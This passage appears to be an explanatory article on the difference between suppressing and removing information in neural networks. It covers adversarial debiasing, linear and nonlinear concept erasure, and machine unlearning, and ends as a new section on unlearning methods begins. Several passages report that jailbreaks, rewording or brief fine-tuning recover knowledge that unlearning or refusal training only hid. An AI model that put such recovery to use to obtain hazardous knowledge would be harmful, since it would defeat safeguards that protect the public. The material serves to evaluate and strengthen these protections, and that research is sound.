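# Suppression without removal in debiasing, unlearning and training-data filtering

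## What it means for a model to hide information or to lack it

Neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI systems, learn from data that often contain information someone would rather keep out of the model, such as a loan applicant's race, a private person's medical history, or the details of a dangerous pathogen. The three main ways engineers try to exclude such information are debiasing the network's internal representations, making a trained model unlearn particular material, and filtering the data before training.

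Debiasing, unlearning and training-data filtering can each end in suppression or in removal. Suppression makes information hard to observe in a model's outputs, or under one particular test, while the information remains in the model. Removal changes a model so that nothing in it still depends on the information. The difference may be invisible to a person who types questions into the system but large to someone who can inspect the model's internals and train it further.

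### Weights, representations and training

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as the label "approve" or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next word. The numbers that the layers multiply by are called weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The list that a layer computes from an input is called a representation of that input, and it differs from one input to the next.

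Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples to reduce the error. A language model's first and by far longest round of training is pretraining, in which it predicts the next word over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is any later, shorter round on a smaller set of examples with a narrower purpose, such as following instructions.

A model's weights are far too small to hold a copy of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text. The paper estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would come to less than 4 gigabytes for this model if the figure holds at that size. Training leaves mostly general patterns in the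 weights, with some passages stored nearly word for word. As *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses, this means that nobody can look up one training example in the weights and delete it like a row in a database.

### Three ways of keeping information out

Suppose an insurer wants a program that reads customers' letters and sets their premiums without regard to gender. Leaving out the gender field does little, because word choice and other details predict gender. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a common remedy. An encoder h turns a text x into a representation h(x), which a classifier uses for the real task. Engineers also train a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute (here gender) from h(x). They adjust the encoder so that the error on the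 real task falls while the adversary's error rises. Even when the adversary does no better than chance, this does not show that the representation no longer contains gender.

Machine unlearning alters a model that has already been trained. Suppose a woman asks a company to erase her personal data, as the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows, with some exceptions. The company deletes her file, but it has already trained a model on it. Bogen and colleagues note that it is still debated whether Article 17 covers trained models, but many machine-learning researchers have read it that way, and discarding a whole model over one request seems extreme. To alter the model instead, engineers choose a forget set, the material it should no longer know, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before. A simple method, gradient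 ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. Developers have since applied such techniques to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Data filtering happens before training, so it doesn't have to remove anything from a model. A developer who does not want a certain website's content in a model can leave every page from that site out of the training data, and text that was never in the training data cannot have shaped the weights. However, the developer has to find all the relevant material in advance, among trillions of words, and pay for another full training run if they later discover some they missed.

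### The input, the representation and the weights

In the insurer example, one customer's letter mentions her maternity leave, so the input reveals her gender. The representation that the network computes from her letter may or may not still reflect it. The weights hold what the network learned from the letters in its training data, such as that maternity leave goes with certain kinds of claim, or perhaps the particulars of one past customer. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes weights from representations by time, since weights represent past data, while the guarantees one wants from representations concern future inputs.

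Debiasing targets a model's representations, while unlearning and filtering target its weights. Success with one does not ensure success with the other. A model whose weights contain no trace of a document can still quote it if a user pastes it into the prompt. A network can also produce a representation that reveals nothing about a particular customer, even though its weights encode a great deal about customers in general.

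Suppression can happen at any stage from the prompt to the answer the user sees. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts suppression methods by whether they act on the input, the hidden representation or the scores from which the model picks its next word. A filter that blocks a chatbot's answer after the model has produced it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Removal as zero mutual information

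Removal has an exact definition, which relies on a notion from information theory called mutual information. Start with uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy, write as H and measure in bits. Somebody guessing a fair coin toss faces one bit of it. The mutual information between two quantities A and B is the amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

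If A is a fair coin toss and B reveals the result, their mutual information is one bit. If the mutual information is zero, A and B are independent, and seeing B doesn't help anyone guess A, regardless of their skill or computing power.

A protected attribute Z has been removed from a representation h(X) when their mutual information, I(h(X); Z), is zero. If Z is gender, for example, someone given only the vector for a random customer could guess that customer's gender no better than someone given nothing.

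Ordinary training does not make a language model lose information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in the transformer, the standard design for language models, different prompts almost surely produce different representations, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The researchers found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and they wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from a model's internal states. If the representation determines the input, it also contains everything the input reveals about a person, so I(h(X); Z) equals I(X; Z). The theorem covers only one family of networks, and deliberately rounding the numbers can give two prompts the same representation. Still, anyone who claims to have debiased such a model has to explain what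 removed the information.

One might object that this sets the bar absurdly high, because information that nobody can extract does no harm. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted messages in cipher as their example. The encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, although nobody without the key can read a word of them. Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable* information. It keeps the subtraction but restricts the guesser to predictors from some limited family V, so that the usable information about Z in a representation R is

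H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

where each term is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach. Processing data can never raise mutual information, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. It can raise usable information, and decryption does exactly that.

In these terms, suppression means that the usable information is close to zero for one family of readers while the mutual information is not. The adversary in debiasing represents one such family. Whether suppression is good enough depends on how sure one can be about who will read the model and with what tools, and anyone who publishes a model's weights has little basis for being sure.

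Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the matching definition for weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world in which it was founded in 1949 and all the training text gives that year. Engineers in each world train a model and apply the same unlearning procedure to it. If the procedure removes the fact, the final weights may still differ because training involves randomness, but someone who inspected every weight could not tell which world a model came from. In symbols, **I(U(θ); Y) = 0**, where θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information.

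Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that nobody could realistically guess from other knowledge. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning shouldn't have to remove that ability. A rough sense of history isn't enough to choose between 1948 and 1949, but a single remaining sentence about the organization's seventy-fifth anniversary in 2023 would still reveal the year.

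*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes a rival definition based on documents. It would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a procedure whose result matches a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning yields the same probability distribution over models as retraining, and approximate unlearning comes within a stated distance of it. This definition often agrees with Deeb and Roger's, but not always. If the founding year appears in both a forgotten encyclopedia article and a newspaper that stays in the data, the retrained model still has it. A procedure can then meet the retraining standard while the mutual information stays at a full bit. Conversely, replacing all the weights with random numbers brings the mutual information to zero but fails the retraining standard, because it wrecks the model and retraining would not.

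Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him. Which definition to use depends on the purpose. A deletion request concerns a person's documents, whereas for hazardous knowledge the fact itself matters, wherever the model learned it.

### Why nobody can measure it directly

Both kinds of mutual information are properties of probability distributions, but experimenters have only samples. For a representation, they would need to know how often each value of Z goes with each possible vector. The vectors are long lists of numbers, so practically every vector in a data set occurs only once. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, one cannot use N samples to certify more mutual information than roughly the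 logarithm of N. This limit matters when the mutual information is large. Gender coded as two values carries at most one bit, and the difficulty there is that showing the information is zero would require ruling out every possible way of reading it.

Information is harder to measure in weights, because the WHO has only one founding year and the developer has usually trained only one model. Morris and colleagues face the same problem when they ask how much a model has memorised. Nobody can compute an entropy from a single sample, so they use a measure based on compression instead. Measuring the WHO case directly would require many training runs, half of them on text altered to give the year as 1949, and then a comparison of the resulting weights. This could be done with a toy model, but nobody is going to do it with a pretraining run over trillions of words.

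### Direct questions, probes and further training

The simplest test of removal is to ask the model for the fact. If an unlearned model gives a wrong answer or declines to answer, it hasn't disclosed the fact under that wording, which may be enough for a developer worried about accidental disclosure. But this is weak evidence of removal, because rewording the question, translating it or adding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) often brings the answer back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning on three levels. The lowest is not revealing the information under ordinary prompting, and the survey reports that most gradient-based methods don't get past it.

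The scores can also mislead, because many benchmarks count low overlap with the reference answer as success. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the data may still produce partly correct answers, whereas a model that refuses everything can score close to a perfect zero. The lowest score is therefore the wrong target. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, makes the same criticism of tests of image classifiers, because one cannot tell from the output alone whether the information is gone or remains intact in an earlier layer.

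A probe looks at those earlier layers. It is a classifier that researchers train on a finished network's representations, using labelled examples, to see what they can read from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, work out what its score means. Let H_q(Z | R) be the average error in bits of a probe q that predicts Z from the representation R. Then

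I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | R)

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the amount by which the probe falls short of the best possible one. Suppose half the customers are women, so that H(Z) is one bit. A probe that is right 60% of the time, and always states a confidence of 60%, has an error of about 0.97 bits, which puts the mutual information at 0.03 bits or more. At 90% the floor rises to about 0.53 bits.

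A probe that reliably beats chance on new examples proves that the information is there. Failure only sets a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with any amount of information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, gives two possible explanations for a low score: the property is absent, or the probe is not expressive enough. Pimentel and colleagues accordingly recommend the best-performing probe one can train, despite a widespread preference for simple ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong evidence that the information is absent, though a later success could overturn it. That seems fair if people have tried hard and used different kinds of probe.

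A successful probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the attribute. This is a serious flaw for a researcher who wants to know which concepts a network works with, but it matters less in debiasing, because an insurer can discriminate just as well using a proxy for gender. A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information, which may be left over from an earlier step of the computation.

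Probes can also miss information in the weights because they read representations. Deeb and Roger mention models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs the internal representations of hazardous prompts. Probes on those models don't reach high accuracy, but jailbreaks still extract the hazardous knowledge.

To test whether the weights still hold the knowledge, researchers train the model a little more and measure how fast the knowledge returns. If a few steps of fine-tuning restore it, the unlearning probably left most of it in place. This is the most thorough of the usual tests, but the number of steps means little without a comparison. Even if the knowledge returns within a hundred steps, a model that had never seen the material might learn it just as fast. Slow recovery doesn't prove removal either, because some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slower.

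### The model that never saw the material

To interpret how quickly an unlearned model recovers knowledge, we need to compare it with a model that never saw the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this second model an oracle. It is trained in the same way, but on data without any of the unwanted content. If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge much faster than the oracle acquires it, unlearning did not remove everything.

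Lee and colleagues used such oracles to show that a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a skill and still have that skill. They trained a small language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the oracle in the same way, was about as slow as the oracle, so the bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights. An arithmetic version, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result. The models were tiny, so the experiment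 doesn't establish how large the head start would be in a commercial system.

The comparison also separates *relearning* from *reteaching*, which can look alike in experiments. Relearning is the recovery of supposedly removed knowledge through further training that does not supply it. Reteaching is further training that does supply the knowledge, and so would teach it even to a model that never had it. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model on a sentence that gives the WHO's founding year, and the model then answers 1948. This tells her nothing about the unlearning, because the oracle would answer 1948 too. If she instead fine-tunes it on the dates of unrelated events and it recovers the WHO's year, she has evidence that the unlearning left the knowledge in the model. Training on Korean text in Lee and colleagues' experiment was reteaching, so only the difference in speed counted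 as evidence there.

Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid reteaching the facts it looks for. They randomly divide a set of independent facts that a model has supposedly unlearned, train the model on one part and test it on the other. In their experiments, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on facts from pretraining. To check the baseline, they invented random birthdays. A model that had never seen them, after training on some, reached at best 31.2% on the rest, where guessing among four options would get 25%. They concede that failing to recover the facts would prove less, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test with all the facts still there. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that harmless fine-tuning data should not bring forgotten content back in a model retrained without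 that content, so any content that does come back in an unlearned model was already there.

For debiasing, the baseline is chance. If half the customers are women, a representation without gender information allows at most 50% correct guesses about gender. A filtered model is its own baseline because it never saw the material, so strictly speaking it cannot relearn it. Anything it does know about the material came from later teaching or from traces in the rest of the data, such as a mention of an anniversary that reveals a founding year.

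Researchers have repeatedly recovered attributes from debiased representations and facts from unlearned models, and anyone who has the material left out of a filtered model can teach it to the model. It is not obvious that these failures share a cause. All three may occur because engineers train against a test and suppress what they meant to remove, or filtering may fail for its own reasons. Which explanation is right matters for two proposals, one to keep hazardous knowledge out of AI systems and the other to keep out human models, meaning anything in a system that represents how people think, judge or behave.

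## Personal attributes that stay readable after debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains an encoder h together with two networks that take its representation h(x) as input. A task classifier c predicts the target label y, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute z.

Elazar and Goldberg used an LSTM as the encoder. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word while updating a running summary. The final summary, a list of 300 numbers, was the representation. The classifier and the adversary were small networks of equal size, each with one hidden layer.

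### Training an encoder against an adversary

Write L for the error of a prediction. Two adjustments happen side by side during training:

- The adversary's weights change so as to lower L(adv(h(x)), z).
- The weights of the encoder and the task classifier change so as to lower L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the adversary makes more mistakes. This can conflict with the main task, since a change that hides z may also degrade information the classifier needs.

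A gradient-reversal layer lets engineers train the encoder and the adversary at the same time. Training computes a gradient for every weight, working backwards from the output to the earlier layers. The gradient shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, where λ is a positive number that the engineers choose. As a result, the adversary's weights change to improve its predictions of z, while the encoder's weights change to make those predictions worse. A larger λ makes hiding z count for more in the encoder's training.

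If the data contain equal numbers from two groups, the adversary's accuracy should fall to 50%. Many engineers would stop testing at that point and conclude that the representation no longer encodes group membership.

### A new probe on debiased tweets

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to use credit or hiring decisions but found no suitable public data, so they used tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. They took the labels from the tweets' emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The other task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the mention deleted.

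The race labels came from 59.2 million tweets for which a statistical model had estimated each author's group from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors, so "race" here largely means dialect. The gender and age labels came from a separate set of 436 Twitter users labelled by hand. Each experiment used about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. The task labels and protected attributes were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

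A probe predicted race with 64.5% accuracy from the representations of a sentiment encoder trained without an adversary. The encoder had not been trained to record race, and happy tweets were equally common in both groups. A network trained directly on race reached 83.9%, so the sentiment encoder had lost some of the information but far from all of it. Probes also predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, and gender and age with about 67% each, from the representations of DeepMoji, a popular encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis.

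After they added the adversary, its accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the training data, it was 49.0%, no better than guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same representations. The probe reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the debiasing.

The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

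| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without debiasing | Probe accuracy after debiasing | Task accuracy without → with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversary was close to 50% in every row. For gender and age, debiasing hardly made a difference to the probe.

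Elazar and Goldberg tried strengthening the adversary, but no setting brought the probe down to chance. They tested hidden layers of up to 8,000 units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once, each with different starting weights. On the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries beat the original. Five adversaries together brought the probe down to 54.8% for race, and to 54.1% for gender on the mention task. With ten adversaries, or with a λ of 5, the encoder could no longer learn sentiment at all. No setting worked best in every case.

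### Why the adversary's failure is weak evidence

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the attribute had been removed from the training tweets and reappeared only in new ones. They trained probes on 90% of the original training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the information remained in the same representations from which the adversary had predicted the attribute only at chance level.

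The probe had the same architecture as the adversary, so the adversary was not too simple to read the attributes. In terms of usable information, which restricts the reader to some family of predictors, the adversary's family contained a better predictor that its training never reached. This was probably because the encoder kept changing. Whenever the adversary found a pattern that gave away race, the encoder received a gradient that weakened that pattern, and what the adversary had learned went out of date. The probe had a frozen encoder and as much time as it needed. An accuracy of 50% therefore shows only that the encoder kept race hidden from one adversary during training, not that race was unreadable.

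Elazar and Goldberg also examined where the information survived. They swapped parts between an encoder that leaked heavily and one that leaked less, and found that the LSTM contributed more to the leakage than the word vectors did. Rare words seem to have played some part too, since the tweets that probes reliably got right contained rarer words than those they got right about half the time. A rare slang word may strongly suggest one group but appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove that signal.

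An accuracy of 56% on balanced data corresponds to only about 0.01 bits per tweet, and 59.7% to about 0.03. But the leak is uneven. When the researchers repeated the race experiment and trained ten probes, at least nine of them classified each of 776 tweets correctly. The expected number would be about 270 if all 10,000 tweets were equally hard and the probes made independent errors. Debiasing was therefore much less effective for some authors than it was on average.

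### Does the leak extend to new people?

Later work has made the gender and age results much less convincing. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, reran those experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They objected that Elazar and Goldberg had trained and tested the probe on random parts of a single sample. The sample had up to a thousand tweets from each of only 436 people, so a probe might pick up quirks of those people that are unrelated to gender or age in general.

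Barrett and colleagues tested the probes on authors held out from the training data. After debiasing, the probes predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, both higher than chance would explain. On other collections, including hotel reviews, social media posts and tweets by 100 newly labelled authors, most results were indistinguishable from guessing, although accuracy for age in blogs was 55.1%. Accuracy also fell for the encoder without debiasing, from which a probe predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on held-out authors but only about 50% or 51% on other kinds of text.

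So the last two rows of the table are weak evidence about whether these encoders would reveal the gender or age of a stranger. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the probe had done better on new tweets than on the old ones, though the new tweets came from the same collection. They describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the main point of the 2018 paper. That seems right, because an adversary at 50% and a probe at 58.5% on the same tweets cannot both be good measures of what those representations contain, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere.

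### The same failure without an adversary

Debiasing can fail in this way even when it involves no adversary. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector based on the company it keeps in a large body of text. These vectors absorb stereotypes, so "nurse" ends up nearer to "she" than to "he". Earlier researchers had measured the gender bias of a word w by its projection onto the difference between two vectors:

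bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One debiasing method sets this projection to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Another trains new embeddings that concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Both methods score very well by the formula.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, half male-biased and half female-biased, and used a standard algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words under the projection method and 85.6% under the retraining method. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias for 88.9% of them under projection and 96.5% under retraining, compared with more than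 98% before debiasing.

The bias stays readable because debiasing moves stereotyped words together. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The formula measures one symptom of the bias, and the methods removed only that symptom. Gonen and Goldberg chose the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary words. But the most stereotyped words are the ones that matter in screening job applications, because a program can learn to score some stereotypically male words higher and then do the same for the rest.

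### What linear erasure guarantees

Instead of training against a single opposing predictor, researchers can prove that a whole class of predictors must fail to recover the attribute. They have done this for linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

An early method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction in the representation that the classifier uses, and repeats. This can take many rounds and destroy a lot of other information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

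Their own method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), needed to delete only 17. It relies on a theorem. For a representation R and an attribute Z, the following statements are equivalent:

- The average of R is the same in every group that Z defines.
- Every number in R has zero covariance with Z.
- No linear predictor of Z from R achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function.

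Log loss, the usual measure of error in training classifiers, is convex. The proof relies on the fact that replacing every vector with its group's average never increases a linear predictor's expected convex loss. If all the group averages are the same, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so it can't do better than a constant prediction.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. It rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with Z, and undoes the rescaling. It doesn't train an opponent, so there is no risk of stopping that training too early.

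The guarantee has a sharp limit, though, and two coin tosses are enough to show it. Let the representation consist of two independent fair bits, B₁ and B₂, and let Z be their exclusive-or, meaning that Z is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. When Z is 0 the representation is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and when Z is 1 it is (0, 1) or (1, 0). The average is (½, ½) in both cases. The covariance of B₁ with Z is

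E[B₁Z] − E[B₁]E[Z] = ¼ − ½ · ½ = 0

and the same goes for B₂. By the theorem, no linear predictor beats a constant guess in log loss. LEACE would find nothing to erase and return the representation unchanged. Yet the representation determines Z completely, so their mutual information is one full bit, and a network with two hidden units can compute Z without error:

Z = max(0, B₁ + B₂) − 2 · max(0, B₁ + B₂ − 1)

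Even the linear guarantee is limited, because it covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. The linear rule "guess 1 if B₁ + B₂ is at least ½" is right in three of the four cases, but a linear probe trained in the usual way, on log loss, would predict a constant instead.

Real representations behave much like the coin tosses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from four image models' representations of face photographs. They measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, because averages estimated from one sample don't exactly match those in another.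 Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. By the definitions used here, LEACE removes only what linear predictors can read, and suppresses the attribute as a whole.

### When the attribute is tied to something worth keeping

Suppose the insurer wants to keep a yes-or-no label in the representation, say whether a customer will make a certain kind of claim. The label is "yes" for 80% of women and 20% of men, and half the customers are women. Anyone who can read the label can guess gender correctly 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

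−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Uncertainty about gender is one bit before the label is known, and knowing the label reduces it by 0.28 bits. No debiasing method can therefore keep the label fully readable and bring the mutual information between the representation and gender below 0.28 bits.

Removing gender completely would therefore reduce accuracy. A prediction that is independent of gender must be "yes" equally often for women and men. If it is "yes" for half of each group, at least 30% of women get the wrong answer, since 80% of them should get a "yes". At least 30% of men also get the wrong answer. No other shared rate gives fewer errors overall, so accuracy can be at most 70%, even if the insurer could otherwise have predicted every claim.

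One could argue that these 0.28 bits are not a real leak, because an insurer entitled to know the label is also entitled to whatever can be inferred from it. On this view, debiasing should remove only what the representation reveals about gender beyond the label. He and colleagues prove that this goal conflicts with removing all information about gender. Because the label is more common among women, a useful prediction of the label that reveals nothing further about gender must come out "yes" more often for women, so it depends on gender. To make the prediction independent of gender, the eraser has to introduce an offset between women and men with the same label, and that offset itself carries information about gender.

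One test used chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the best attack on the representations alone detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. This was lower than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor would probably have approved the release. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE also reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

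He and colleagues' alternative equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It brought the diagnostic score back up to 0.865, while the leak within each diagnosis stayed about the same, at 0.767. This is a better trade-off than LEACE offers, but it hardly removes the attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg had seen a related effect with tweets. When they selected the data so that one racial group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, a probe predicted race from the encoder without debiasing with 73.5% accuracy, up from 64.5%. They trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it couldn't succeed from sentiment alone. The encoder had learned more about race because race now helped to predict sentiment. Training with one adversary reduced the probe's accuracy to 60.6%, and training with five reduced it to 58.6%.

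### How far nonlinear erasure gets

To stop nonlinear probes, an eraser has to make the groups' representations alike in every respect, not just on average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, July 2025) described this as largely an open problem. Its method looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations as similar as possible across groups. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the attribute but also more of the other information in the representations.

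Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report the first big step beyond partial erasure. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. It works in stages, reorganising the representation after each one so that useful information is easier to preserve in the next. They tested the results with several nonlinear probes and used the score of the most successful one. On three standard benchmarks, two of them built from the same collection of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used for race, that probe's accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods and about chance after Obliviator.

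At first, nonlinear erasure removed much of the useful information along with the attribute. In one benchmark, the task is to predict people's professions from short biographies while hiding their gender. A linear classifier on BERT's original representations gets about 79% of professions right. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that with Obliviator, this accuracy fell to about 56% once gender prediction was near chance, or to 61% if Obliviator could use the profession labels during erasure. The paper's own method kept accuracy at about 74% without those labels, while probes got gender right around 56% of the time, roughly chance on this data set.

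Simai and colleagues train an encoder whose output should be independent of gender, together with a decoder that must rebuild the original representation from that output plus the person's gender. If the decoder succeeds, the encoder has discarded only gender. They prove that if reconstruction and independence are both perfect, the encoder removes all gender information and preserves as much other information as possible. The theorem assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of gender to begin with, which is untrue of biographies in which some professions are mostly female. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal result. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only slight damage.

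Akbari and colleagues noticed that erasure reduced accuracy less on representations from more capable language models. On DeepSeek's representations, with profession labels available, Obliviator hid gender with only a mild loss of accuracy. They suggest that the trade-off may reflect how a particular model entangles information more than any real link between gender and profession. That may well explain much of the trade-off, but the 80/20 arithmetic still applies wherever there is a real link. They also found that skewed samples, in which one group supplied most of the happy tweets, made the trade-off worse.

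These are large improvements on 2018, but the evidence for them is still that the probes people have tried failed to recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect an attribute against every nonlinear probe without wrecking the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted, and erasing it would require finding something that nobody can detect without the key. Ordinary representations probably don't hide attributes that well, but nobody has shown where they fall between the coin-toss example and the encrypted case.

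### Whether fair decisions need full removal

Adversarial debiasing cut the probe's accuracy at predicting race from 64.5% to 56.0% in one task and from 71.5% to 63.1% in the other, and Elazar and Goldberg themselves call it effective at reducing leakage. A reduction may be enough for someone whose goal is fair decisions.

Any yes-or-no decision can also serve as a guess about the protected attribute. If the two groups are equally large and their approval rates differ by a gap g, guessing the group from the decision is right with probability ½ + g/2. So if no classifier can predict race from a representation with more than 56% accuracy, no decision based on that representation can produce a gap of more than 12 percentage points. At 64.5% the limit is 29 points. A decision rule would reach these limits only if it sorted people by race as well as possible. However, the limits hold only if no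 better probe exists, and the 59.7% accuracy on new tweets already puts the limit at 19 points or more.

The classifier that makes the decision is also only one of the models that could recover the attribute, and it is often simple. If it is linear, linear erasure addresses it directly. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how often a profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men overall, but not within each profession.

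Even complete removal of an attribute wouldn't guarantee fairness. With balanced data like Elazar and Goldberg's, a representation free of the attribute guarantees equal approval rates but not equal error rates, although they argue in an appendix that it guarantees both. Suppose that half the women and half the men who apply for a loan would repay it. A bank approves 90% of the women who would repay and 10% of the women who wouldn't, but 60% of the men who would repay and 40% of the men who wouldn't. It approves half of each group, so its decisions reveal nothing about gender, but a man who would repay is four times as likely to be turned down as a woman who would. Simai and colleagues also warn that concept erasure doesn't guarantee fairness.

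A company that controls the final classifier can test its decisions for gaps like these and correct them, whatever remains in the representation. A hospital that sends its X-ray representations to other institutions doesn't have that control, and any recipient that knows which of its own patients had a chest tube can train a new probe. If nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either an eraser designed to stop them or protection outside the representation, such as restricted access and data-use agreements.

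## Unlearned knowledge that returns after further training

Developers use unlearning when a trained model has knowledge they want to remove. Deleting the offending text and retraining from scratch would be the safest remedy, but few companies could afford to repeat pretraining for every deletion request or newly discovered hazard. Training the model to refuse certain questions is cheap, but the knowledge remains, and anyone with a working jailbreak can get it. Unlearning is meant to be nearly as secure as retraining at close to the cost of refusal training.

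### How the main methods change a model

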